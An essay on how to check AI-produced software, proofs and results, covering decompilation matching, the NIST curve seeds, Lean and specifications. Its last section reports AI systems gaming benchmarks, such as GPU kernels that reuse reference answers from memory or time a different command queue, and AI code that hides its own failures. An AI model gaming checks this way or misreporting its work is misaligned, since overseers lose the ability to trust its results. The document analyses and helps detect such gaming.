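Sometimes a tester can check a program without any test inputs. If two programs consist of the same machine instructions and data, they behave alike on every input. Hobbyists rely on this when they reconstruct the source code of old video games. In *matching decompilation*, they write source code, compile it with the original developers' tools, and compare the result with the finished game. Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, requires the same registers and the same order of instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI agents have become very good at this, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of their success to having the original program, which they can check their work against.

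Maurice Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes his attempt to use AI agents to make an accurate and complete recreation of a popular first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. In the first month the agents wrote very readable code that was "semantically wrong", with some logic invented, other logic missing and incorrect data types. A reviewer agent approved this code because it had no objective standard to judge it by and was swayed by the comments in which the other agents justified their changes. Trying to rescue the code took longer than starting again would have.

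Heumann's team then wrote a script that compares each rebuilt function with the original program. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched. Once a function matches, it doesn't matter how plausible the code looks or what the agent wrote about it. The script skips the bytes that hold addresses in calls and data references, because those addresses change when the code moves. It checks instead that the calls and references lead to the right targets.

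The script can't show whether the 16% of functions that are present but don't match are correct, since different instructions can compute the same result. Heumann has said on X that the game is fully playable. That is useful evidence about those functions, but like ordinary testing, it depends on what players happen to try.

According to playground.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, Aditya Singh's agents needed less than a week to produce a complete match for a debug build of another game, *Resident Evil 4*, including its main program and all 110 add-on modules. Such a match makes the new source code a reliable guide to how the build works. The code contains, for example, the exact formula for the game's hidden difficulty adjustment, which players had been unable to work out from memory dumps. But the build is a prototype from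 November 2004, so anyone applying the formula to the retail game should first check that it holds there.

A match also doesn't show that the original programmers wrote similar code. Singh and the agents had to insert 782 special markers, including empty pieces of assembly code, to make the compiler produce the right bytes. Lewis thinks a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. Singh published source code that compiles to the same program, including any bugs it had, but by Lewis's standard it is too strong to call this "the source code of *Resident Evil 4*".

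A near match is much weaker evidence than an exact match. Researchers at the security company Intezer had agents rebuild a piece of malware, and a comparison tool scored the copy as 92.8% similar to the original. The researchers said of the score, "That is a statement about shape," and checked behaviour separately (Help Net Security, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, 2026). The separate check was needed because if an agent reverses one comparison in a program of a million instructions, the copy is almost identical to the original but may do the opposite of what it should.

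### Certificates and the seeds of the NIST curves

Matching needs an original to compare with, but for some problems the answer itself contains what a checker needs. Anyone who doubts that 2,021 is the product of two smaller whole numbers can multiply 43 by 47. These two numbers are a *certificate*, an output that lets anyone check the answer without trusting how it was found.

In October 2026 a Claude model produced a certificate that settled a question cryptographers had argued about for years. Many secure internet connections depend on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that, for each curve, the designers scrambled a number called a seed with a standard function and used the output to set some of the curve's parameters. Anyone could repeat these steps, and the standard's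 makers called the curves "verifiably at random", as Valsorda noted in 2023 when announcing a bounty for the origin of the seeds. But repeating the steps confirms only that a curve came from its seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had searched for seeds that gave curves with a secret weakness.

The published seed for the curve P-256 came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the number 871696354, which is how a computer clock represents a moment on 16 August 1997. If the output is taken one byte at a time and cut into blocks of 20 bytes, the 1,842nd block is the seed. Before this was known, the best available story, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts it, was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had scrambled a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

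Coincidence can be ruled out. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If the generator could start at any of them and we allow about 8,000 blocks (2¹³) from each start, it can produce about 2³⁹ candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 1 in 2¹²¹. The same recipe, with other clock times, also yields the seeds of the other curves.

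By comparison, the clue that led Claude to the answer was weak. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes a program the model wrote to compare the seeds with 34 combinations of random number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, as they would be if drand48's close relative lrand48 had produced them. Anthropic put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810. Testing 34 combinations made a coincidence more likely, so a sceptic could reasonably have discounted that figure. Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point. Once the recipe reproduced the seeds exactly, neither this objection nor any other fault in Claude's reasoning would matter.

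Valsorda wrote a separate program to follow the recipe and obtained the seeds, which guards against an error in Anthropic's code. The program also found about twice as many valid seeds as were published, including the 876th candidate for P-256, a detail that some reports missed. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, for example, reported that each published seed was the first candidate to give a valid curve. Nobody has found a convincing reason why the other valid seeds were left out. The origin of the seed for another curve, B-163, is also unexplained. So is the origin of the base points, a separate ingredient of each curve, for P-256 and three other curves.

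The unexplained choices leave some room for suspicion, and Valsorda calculated how much. If the NSA had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying method cryptographers had proposed for planting a weak curve needed 70 bits. Valsorda's figure doesn't count the choice of generator, but even a thousand alternative generators would add only 10 bits.

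Anthropic also announced that the model found the answer in under half an hour without being told where to look. The certificate is not evidence for this, because drand48 produces the same bytes from a given starting number no matter who supplies it. Checking this claim requires a record of the model's work.

### What Lean checks

A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of Lean, its kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. If a step is missing or invalid, the proof fails. But authors can add their own axioms or leave gaps under a placeholder, so a reader should use the one-line command that lists everything the proof assumes. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for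 other people to write independent versions and check the proof again.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the announcement. Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0 because its main mathematical library defines division by zero that way for convenience. The proof is correct, but someone who announced that a computer had discovered the value of 1/0 would have misread the library's definition of division.

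Definitions mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in three ways. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. OpenAI's proof shows that, for every such c, an algorithm can solve the problem in fewer steps.

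Stating that in Lean requires defining a "step". Theorists have known since the 1970s that an idealised computer able to multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step could solve 3-SAT very quickly. Under that definition the theorem would be old and of little interest, but Lean would still accept it. In this case there is good evidence outside Lean that the statement is the intended one. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. Specialists who had worked with the hypothesis for years are unlikely to have missed a strange definition of a step.

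P versus NP is still open. To prove that P equals NP, somebody would need an algorithm for 3-SAT whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would need about 10³⁰ steps, against 10¹² for n³. (I.e. "faster than exponential" covers a wide range of speeds, many of them hopeless in practice.)

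Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard". Those proofs are still valid and would pass in Lean, but because the hypothesis has been refuted, they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard.

OpenAI's other major October result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The Millennium Prize problem, as officially described by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, requires a proof that a non-trivial theory of this kind exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's AI proved existence, which settles half of the problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) covers the proof. The mass gap was still open in late November, so the headline "AI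 solves a Millennium Prize problem" would be false even though the proof is correct.

The word "non-trivial" in Jaffe and Witten's description matters because physicists have long had theories of particles that never interact, and these satisfy the usual axioms for a quantum field theory. If the formal statement had required only a theory that satisfies the axioms, one of these would have been enough. The definitions have to tie the theory to Yang–Mills, and it takes people who know the physics to judge whether they do. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Proof checkers do not check whether earlier work is credited. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests.

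Even a faithful statement can mislead readers who take it as a practical result. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports on a quantum algorithm, found by a Claude model, for mathematical problems related to those behind the new post-quantum encryption standards. Anthropic published Lean versions of the main claims. The theorem is about how the algorithm's running time grows. The algorithm is fast in theory as the problems grow in a particular way, but at the sizes in actual use it is far slower than known attacks, and the standards remain unbroken.

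### What the specification leaves out

These cases suggest that a perfect check only moves the difficulty from the program to the specification. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules out every wrong answer, but a program could still try every possible order until it reached the sorted one. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. The program would be provably correct but useless, because the specification set no limit on running time.

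In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved the correctness of a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. The program finds the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two. The proof treated positions as whole numbers with no maximum, but a typical integer on a computer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. On a list of more than about a billion items, the sum can pass this limit and turn negative. Joshua Bloch described the error in *Extra, Extra - Read All About It* (2006) and admitted that he had put the same one into Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

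The argument is right that a proof can leave out something users need, but it is less convincing as a reason to think little of proofs. Bentley's proof ruled out the usual mistakes in a binary search, and it missed only one assumption, which a programmer could fix in one line. A specification for sorting takes two or three sentences however long the program is, and far more people can judge those sentences than the code.

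The argument is much stronger for a program like Bun. A full specification would have to include everything its users depend on, down to how it handles a stray byte at the end of a text, and nobody has written one. The closest thing was the old Zig version, which had at least 128 bugs.

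## Whether the artifact works by the means claimed

A sorting program that tries every possible order looks the same as an efficient one when the list is short. A program's *behaviour* is whatever an observer can record from outside, including its answers and how long they take. Its *mechanism* is the internal process that produces its results. Tests record only behaviour, but many announcements also include claims about mechanism, for example that a browser has its own engine or that a server checks permissions.

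### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a person types. He described a machine that behaves perfectly but has almost nothing inside.

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine searches the stored list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints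 the fourth sentence. All its replies make sense, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block answers the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers by arguing that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could find answers nobody had put into it. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block admits to having no account of what kind of processing intelligence requires, and offers only a clear case of a machine that lacks it. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the argument and holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

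Block's machine is useful for thinking about software whichever side is right. Nobody could build it, because even if a person could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10⁶⁰ branches, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But a table that passes a known test suite needs just one entry per test. A program with 282 stored answers could pass the 282 tests of kiankyars' small database engine and fail on almost any other query, because a real table has answers only to the questions its maker expected. Block's machine avoids this problem because he stipulates that it has a good reply to everything.

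### When the inside does not matter

People who are shown a working program sometimes say that if the outputs are right, the inside does not matter. This argument has three premises:

1. The outputs that somebody checked are right.
2. Those outputs cover everything the claim is about.
3. The claim is only about outputs, and not about how the program produces them.

The conclusion follows if all three are true. They are true of a certificate, such as Claude's recipe for the NIST seeds, and can be true of a one-off answer. Suppose someone asks an AI for a script to rename 40 files, looks at the 40 new names and deletes the script. It doesn't matter whether the script applied a general rule or contained a list of 40 names. But the list wouldn't work if the same script had to rename a different set of files next week.

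Most software has to handle inputs that nobody has tested, so checking a few outputs does not establish the second premise. A large random sample from real use can support it without anyone examining how the software works. Without such a sample, knowing the mechanism helps the checker judge whether a passed test is evidence about other inputs. A program that sorts by comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping those in the wrong order treats 3, 1, 2 much as it treats 30, 10, 20, so a pass on one list is evidence that it will sort the other correctly. The same pass would not be evidence if the program looked up its answers in a table.

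The third premise is false whenever a claim names a method. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but a claim that Jones is a genius would be false, and no analysis of the moves could show this. In the argument about Cursor's browser, "from scratch" was also a claim about method.

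A claim that a program is secure also covers more than the outputs people usually check. An attacker chooses the inputs, and the program should refuse many of them, but a demonstration of ordinary use never tests those refusals.

### A database that read every row

The 576,000-line rewrite of SQLite mentioned earlier gave correct answers but was too slow. A language model wrote it in Rust, and it compiled and passed all its tests. In March 2026 a developer published benchmarks of it, including one that looked up 100 rows by primary key, the value that identifies a row, in a 100-row table. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,171 times as long.

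The rewrite was generally about 298 times slower. The lookup was about 68 times worse than that, which suggested a specific fault in the code that decides how to find a row.

SQLite stores rows in a tree, sorted by a number that each row has. To find row 57, it starts at the top of the tree and rules out a large part of the remaining rows at each step. If each step halves what is left, searching 100 rows takes about seven steps. The rewrite also had a working tree search, but its planner, the part that selects how to carry out a query, used the search only if the query referred to the row number as rowid, \_rowid\_ or oid. SQLite accepts these names, but it also lets programmers declare a column, often called id, as another name for the row number. The rewrite's planner did not treat such a column as the row number, so to find the row whose id was 57, the rewrite read all 100 rows and compared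 each id with 57.

The code contained a tree search, and tests of that search could pass, but queries by id returned the right rows without ever calling it. Similarly, Cursor's browser contained a JavaScript engine that was switched off.

The developer blamed the slow lookup on this reading of the whole table, but a fault found in the code need not account for the whole delay. One hundred lookups in a table of 100 rows take 10,000 comparisons, whereas the tree search would take about 700 steps, a factor of about 14. Multiplying that by the general slowdown factor of 298 gives roughly 4,300, but the measured factor was almost five times larger. The time per comparison also suggests that reading the whole table does not explain the full delay. If the 10,000 comparisons took up all 1,815 milliseconds, each lasted 0.18 milliseconds. A modern processor can carry out several hundred thousand instructions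 in that time, and comparing two whole numbers takes only a handful.

So other overhead, either per row or per query, must also slow the lookup. The planner function is still faulty, but repairing it alone probably wouldn't make the lookup as fast as SQLite's.

Two simple experiments would show how much the fault slows lookups. The first is to repeat the benchmark with 1,000 rows. A full read then needs ten times as many comparisons per lookup, while a tree search goes from about seven steps to ten. If the time per lookup rises about tenfold, the time is going into reading rows, and if it hardly changes, most of it is a fixed amount per query. The second is to look up the same row by `rowid` instead of `id`. The planner recognises that name and uses the tree, so the difference between the two times is the time lost by not using it.

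### Missing refusals in a Matrix server

Slowness can be measured from outside during normal use, but a missing permission check causes no delay or wrong answer until somebody does something forbidden.

Matrix is an open chat system in which many independently run servers, called homeservers, keep copies of the same chat room and send each other signed records of what happens in it. Each server must apply the same rules about which records to accept. For example, it must reject an ordinary member's attempt to ban a moderator.

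*Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, posted by Nick Kuntz on 27 January 2026, described a homeserver that ran on Workers, a Cloudflare service that runs customers' code without their having to manage a server. The introductory file of the linked code initially called it "production-grade", The Stack reported. The first version of the post presented the homeserver as complete and already in use by a team at Cloudflare.

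Programmers often write "TODO" in code to mark unfinished work. Jade Ellis, a Matrix developer whose reaction appears in *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026), found the code "littered with" notes such as "TODO: Check authorisation". According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims*, one of these notes was in the code that establishes who a user is. The code also lacked the method Matrix servers use to settle conflicting records.

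Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, replied on Matrix.org that the post had "severely overclaimed the scope of the project". The code did not check permissions, and Hodgson compared it to a filesystem that ignores them. But he also thought the demonstration succeeded in showing how Workers operate, and that the code could become the basis of a working server. These judgements are compatible because the criticism is about a production-grade homeserver and the praise is about a demonstration.

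About six hours after publication, Cloudflare added a notice that the post described "a proof of concept and a personal project". The code's introductory file now also called it a proof of concept. Hodgson's reply more or less supports this much weaker claim. Cloudflare also revised parts of the body, which no longer presents the homeserver as complete or as already in use by a team. But Kuntz still lists event authorization and conflict resolution among the things the project ported, both of which critics had found missing. Readers had some reason for suspicion even without opening the code. The updated post says Kuntz started from Synapse, but later refers to lessons from "porting Tuwunel", a different homeserver. It also describes a program in TypeScript but illustrates it with samples of Rust.

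A demonstration of normal use could not have revealed the missing checks. Compare a server that checks permissions with one that doesn't:

| Request | Server with the check | Server without it |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator bans a member | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| An ordinary member bans a moderator | Refuses | Carries it out |

Only the second request distinguishes the two servers, and colleagues trying out a chat server have little reason to send it. If they use the server for a month and everything works, that outcome was equally likely with or without the check, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change one's confidence in the check. A longer trial with the same well-behaved users wouldn't help.

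Kuntz stressed that the sender's device encrypts each message, so the server never receives the unencrypted text. Encryption protects the content of messages, but it does not control who may ban a member or change a room's settings.

A tester has to send the server requests it should refuse. Each should be paired with a similar request that the server should allow, because a server that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. One correct refusal is also weak evidence of others, since a program may enforce a rule in one place and not in another. The tester can take the list of required refusals from the specification, which doesn't depend on what the programmer remembered to implement.

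### Searching for stubs and silent fallbacks

A *stub* is a placeholder that has the name of a real function but does none of its work. Searching the Matrix server's code for "TODO" takes a few seconds and would have found several unfinished checks. But the search only works if the programmer or the AI left a note. Commenters on Hacker News reported that a revision labelled "Clean up code comments" soon removed the notes without adding the checks. The server was no safer, but the same search would then find nothing.

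A more thorough search looks for code structured like a stub, such as a permission function that returns "yes" for every request. This works without any notes, but it still can't find a function that nobody wrote.

A *silent fallback* is harder to notice. When the intended mechanism fails, the program switches to a substitute without reporting it. A weather program might lose its connection to the forecasting service and keep displaying yesterday's forecast as today's. Anyone who saw the screen would think the connection still worked.

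*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) offers 15 checks for code that hides its own failures. They look for what Parris calls *failure truthfulness*, which means that what a program reports should match whether it succeeded. In one example, a function tries to save data and, if the save fails, logs a warning but still returns the status "ok". The data is lost, but the program that called the function continues as if it had been saved. A test in which the save succeeds won't expose the problem.

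Parris's scanner applies 13 of the checks automatically and leaves two to a person. Parris ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 attributed to humans, matched by language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 severe findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The clearest difference was in code that catches an error and suppresses it, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. Several other checks found about as many problems in both groups, and the check for unsupervised background tasks found more in the human files.

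Some of these pattern matches will be harmless, since a programmer may suppress an error for a good reason. A few files can also skew averages like these. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, one file produced 22 of the 32 severe findings in the human-written TypeScript. For the larger comparison, Parris took at most four files from any project, which limits the influence of a project but not of a single bad file.

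Parris suggests that this happens because models learn partly from human ratings, and raters may punish a crash more than a quiet wrong answer. This is plausible, but the file comparison does not test it. Parris recognises that testing it would require comparing models before and after such training.

Parris also asked a language model to apply the checks. On two files where the scanner had reported seven and eight failed checks, the model marked every one of those checks as passed. Parris takes this as a sign that AI reviewers overlook the same faults that AI programmers introduce. But no human judged the disputed findings, so the scanner may equally have reported too many failures.

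Parris warns that a pass does not mean a program is safe, and that the scanner is weak at finding problems spread over several files. The Matrix server shows that the checks can also miss code that never verifies whether a request is allowed, because they look for concealed failures and such code produces none.

### Reading, listing and tracing

The alternative is to read the code. At 300 lines an hour, 576,000 lines would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of full-time work, so in practice a reader needs a measurement to show where to start, as the slow lookup did for the SQLite rewrite. Reading only where measurements point misses faults that don't affect them, such as most missing permission checks.

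Reviewers who read every line can also fail to notice that required code is missing. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion recalled an earlier Cloudflare library for OAuth, a standard way of letting one service sign a user in to another. Claude had written much of the code, and the company had announced that security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. According to a later security advisory, the library did not check the address it sent users to after they signed in, although the standard requires this check. Some commenters concluded that the company had lied about the review. Another suggested that reviewers tend to ask whether each line makes sense and forget to ask whether any required lines are missing. The advisory alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second is enough to account for the error.

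Listing a program's outside libraries is much quicker, and nindalf found the borrowed parser in Cursor's browser this way. The list leaves out code that somebody copied into the project by hand. It may also leave out other programs that the artifact calls while it runs. A "new" database could pass difficult queries to a copy of SQLite already on the computer and return the answers as its own. Running it on a machine with no network connection and little else installed would expose this. The list can also include libraries that the program never uses.

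To find out which parts of a program produce its result, a tester can *trace* it, recording which code runs for a given input. SQLite has a simple built-in version of this, which prints a plan for any query. In the plan, SCAN means that SQLite will go through a table row by row, and SEARCH means that it will use a key or an index. A user of the SQLite User Forum posted two plans for a query that ran more slowly in version 3.47.0 than in version 3.31.1. The older version searched a table called dat by its primary key, and the newer one scanned it. The plans show where the versions differ, but they don't prove that the scan caused the delay, because the two versions also handled the tables in a different order. A trace of the SQLite rewrite would similarly have shown a scan in place of the expected search.

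A printed query plan is itself an output, and a badly written database could print SEARCH and then read every row. A debugger or profiler is safer because it is a separate tool that observes the program as it runs. But its trace covers only the inputs that somebody tried. It also can't show that the code that ran contributed to the answer, since a program may do a calculation and then discard the result.

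### Changing the input or removing a part

A tester who suspects that a program has stored its answers can change the inputs so that the right answer stays the same or changes in a known way. For instance, shuffling a list should not change the sorted result, but a program that has memorised the original list will probably fail on the shuffled one. This method also catches some AI-written GPU programs that score well by reusing the reference answer, because that answer is wrong for new numbers. But it catches only shortcuts that produce wrong answers on the changed inputs. Shuffling the rows in the SQLite benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because the rewrite would still have found the right row by reading them all.

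The most direct way to test a claim about how something works is to remove the part that supposedly produces the result and see whether the result still occurs. A quantum computing contest in April 2026 gives a clear example, although it was not about AI-written code. Project Eleven, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a secret key with an IBM quantum computer. The key had 15 bits according to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, and 17 according to commenters on Hacker News. Researcher Yuval Adam replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's published code with an ordinary source of random numbers, changed little else, and still recovered the key.

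The quantum computer supplied measurements, and an ordinary computer used them to work out candidate keys and checked each one against the public key. By the rule of three, random guesses will include the right key 95% of the time if there are about three times as many guesses as possible keys. A 17-bit key has 131,072 possible values, so about 390,000 guesses are enough. Lelli wrote in the notes that random noise could recover the key when the number of measurements was much larger than the number of possible keys.

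Anyone could verify that the recovered key was correct, but the prize was for the method of finding it, which verifying the key did not establish.

Someone on Hacker News asked if the quantum hardware had at least been faster. That was the right question, because if random numbers had needed a hundred times as many attempts, the quantum computer would have contributed something even though the key could be recovered without it. But Adam had found that random numbers had success rates "statistically indistinguishable" from those of the IBM runs.

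Project Eleven's founder, Alex Pruden, defended the result as incremental progress in a young field and complained that critics were changing the criteria for success. Gidney (2026) reports in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* that the organisers have since accepted his criticism and advice.

A larger key would have made the comparison more informative. With a 50-bit key, 10,000 random guesses would succeed about once in a hundred billion attempts, so a quantum computer that found the key from 10,000 measurements would clearly have contributed something. The replacement test still could not show that the computer had found the key without being given it. If someone who already knew the key had built it into the quantum circuit, the circuit could return it and random numbers would fail.

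## Results that satisfy the measurement but not the task

*Gaming a check* means satisfying the measurement without doing the task, as a quantum circuit with the secret key built in would. When an AI system does this, researchers usually call it *reward hacking*, because such systems often learn or search by trying to raise a score, called the reward. But a score can also be misleadingly high for more ordinary reasons, and critics often call a false result cheating before they know the cause.

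### Four explanations for a score that is too good

Suppose an AI system writes a sorting program, and a benchmark shows it running twice as fast as the *baseline*, the existing program it is meant to replace. That figure could be misleading in at least four ways.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | The program drops repeated numbers, which saves time, and the tests contain no repeats | It fails on ordinary inputs, and nothing in the code refers to the tests |
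| Overfitting to the benchmark | The program is fast only on lists of 1,000 numbers, the one length in the benchmark | Its answers are right everywhere, but its lead disappears on a holdout |
| Gaming a check | The program recognises the benchmark's lists and returns stored answers | The code relies on something that exists only in the test, and the score collapses when the tester changes it |
| Faulty measurement | The clock stops before the program has finished | The clock also gives wrong times for programs known to be honest |

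An overfitted program can still be useful. Someone who sorts only lists of 1,000 numbers would get its full benefit, and the claim fails only because it was about sorting in general.

A tester can look for a faulty measurement before examining the new program. If the benchmark compares the baseline with itself, the speed-up should be close to 1. An empty program should fail the benchmark.

These explanations can also combine. Gaming usually depends on a fault in the measurement, and a search can turn an accidental bug into something that looks like gaming. For example, a system might write a thousand programs and keep the fastest one that passes its tests. If one program skips half the work by mistake and the tests miss this, the system will select it, even if no model was trying to game the tests.

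Intent doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to use the sorting program, because the program fails on the same inputs either way. It does matter when judging the maker, such as when deciding whether to trust the same model's other work or whether a company misled its customers. Evidence of intent has to come from how the program was made. Code that names a particular test is strong evidence if the AI had been told not to write such code, while an AI's own account of its shortcuts is weaker evidence.

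### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. A *kernel* is a program that runs on a GPU, and programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs with a system called CUDA. Many AI researchers use PyTorch, a library with ready-made kernels, so faster replacements could save a lot of computing time.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write such replacements. According to Gareth Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the replacements ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch did.

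In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), models translated a PyTorch operation into a GPU program and then proposed new versions, four at a time. A grader timed the versions whose answers matched PyTorch's. The models were then shown up to five of the correct programs so far, ordered from slowest to fastest, and wrote the next batch. A loop like this favours the fastest program that passes the grader, even if that program does no work.

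The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch operations and networks. The speed-ups in the paper's own table were much smaller than those in the announcement. The median was 1.34 over all 250 tasks and 1.52 over the 186 tasks on which the new program at least matched PyTorch.

An X user called main_horse tested one of the programs by changing the order of the runs. The new program's answer was right when it ran after PyTorch and wrong when it ran first. A correct program gives the same answer in either order, so this one had to be getting something from the PyTorch run.

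One AI-generated GPU program was getting the right answer from memory that PyTorch had already used. A GPU program needs memory for its output, and PyTorch can give it a block without clearing it first. If PyTorch has just used that block, the right answer may still be there. The new program could then write little or nothing and still pass the grader's check. An outside measurement found that the program took three times as long as PyTorch.

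METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described the same fault six days before the date on Sakana's paper. By reading the programs, METR had found and removed a result that was "way too fast" and apparently came from reused memory. Lange and colleagues also report checking their top programs for exploits, but an outsider found the fault in theirs.

Over a few days, the company came to describe the problem as more extensive. The paper credits main_horse and describes the exploit as affecting "a small percentage of cases". By 24 February, Halfacree reports, the company had changed this to "a number of cases" in a statement and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and promised a revision. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha put the preliminary corrected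 gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means programs 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

The company's researchers returned to the problem in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system with newer models on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the excluded programs had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. On the researchers' own stricter benchmark, the system still produced programs up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. So the ability announced in February was real, but far smaller than the company had said.

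Some of the September programs were overfitted, although they did not game the measurement. The researchers had tuned each program for speed on a single input size. At other sizes, the speed advantage shrank for two simple operations, but a program for part of a larger image-recognition network kept its advantage.

### Known tricks and physical limits

KernelBench's makers later revised it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four patterns of gaming that people had found in AI-written GPU programs:

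- The program calls an existing library and does no new work of its own. In *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write GPU programs, smaller models often copied the PyTorch original into their answers.
- The AI writes a new GPU program, but the submitted code never runs it, much as the SQLite rewrite never used its tree search for queries by id.
- The program does nothing and picks up the reference answer from memory, as in Sakana's case.
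- The program does its work in one queue of GPU commands while the clock watches another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that their model had learned to do this. It gained an 18-fold speed-up on paper, while the real speed was unchanged.

The lab warns that new exploits appear whenever somebody closes the known ones, so it also recommends a check that works even when the exploit is unknown. A chip can carry out only a limited number of operations per second, which sets a minimum time for many tasks.

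Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, because each of the 4,096² entries in the result requires 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A chip with a peak of 20 trillion operations a second therefore needs at least 6.9 milliseconds.

To do this in 0.1 milliseconds on that chip, an AI-written program would have to run at about 69 times the chip's peak speed, so a tester can reject such a claim without reading any code. The peak also limits the possible speed-up. If the existing library takes 10 milliseconds, a program that performs the same operations can be at most about 1.46 times as fast.

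The lab's example uses Nvidia's H100, which can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices between the chip and its memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum total time is 0.138 milliseconds.

If the reported time is below the limit, either the report or an assumption behind the limit is wrong. A time above the limit proves little, since a program can cheat and still be slow. The peak is higher for less precise numbers, for example, so a tester who calculates the limit for 32-bit numbers must check that the program uses them. The limit can also be too high if the program uses Strassen's method, known since 1969, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the count above.

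KernelBench also had faults that affected programs that did the tasks as intended. Some tasks finished in a few microseconds, and much of that time was start-up. One simple operation took 13 microseconds. If start-up took 10 of those (an invented figure), a program that did the remaining work twice as fast would finish in 11.5 microseconds, making it only 13% faster overall. The lab enlarged this task until it took about 7 milliseconds, so that start-up time hardly matters.

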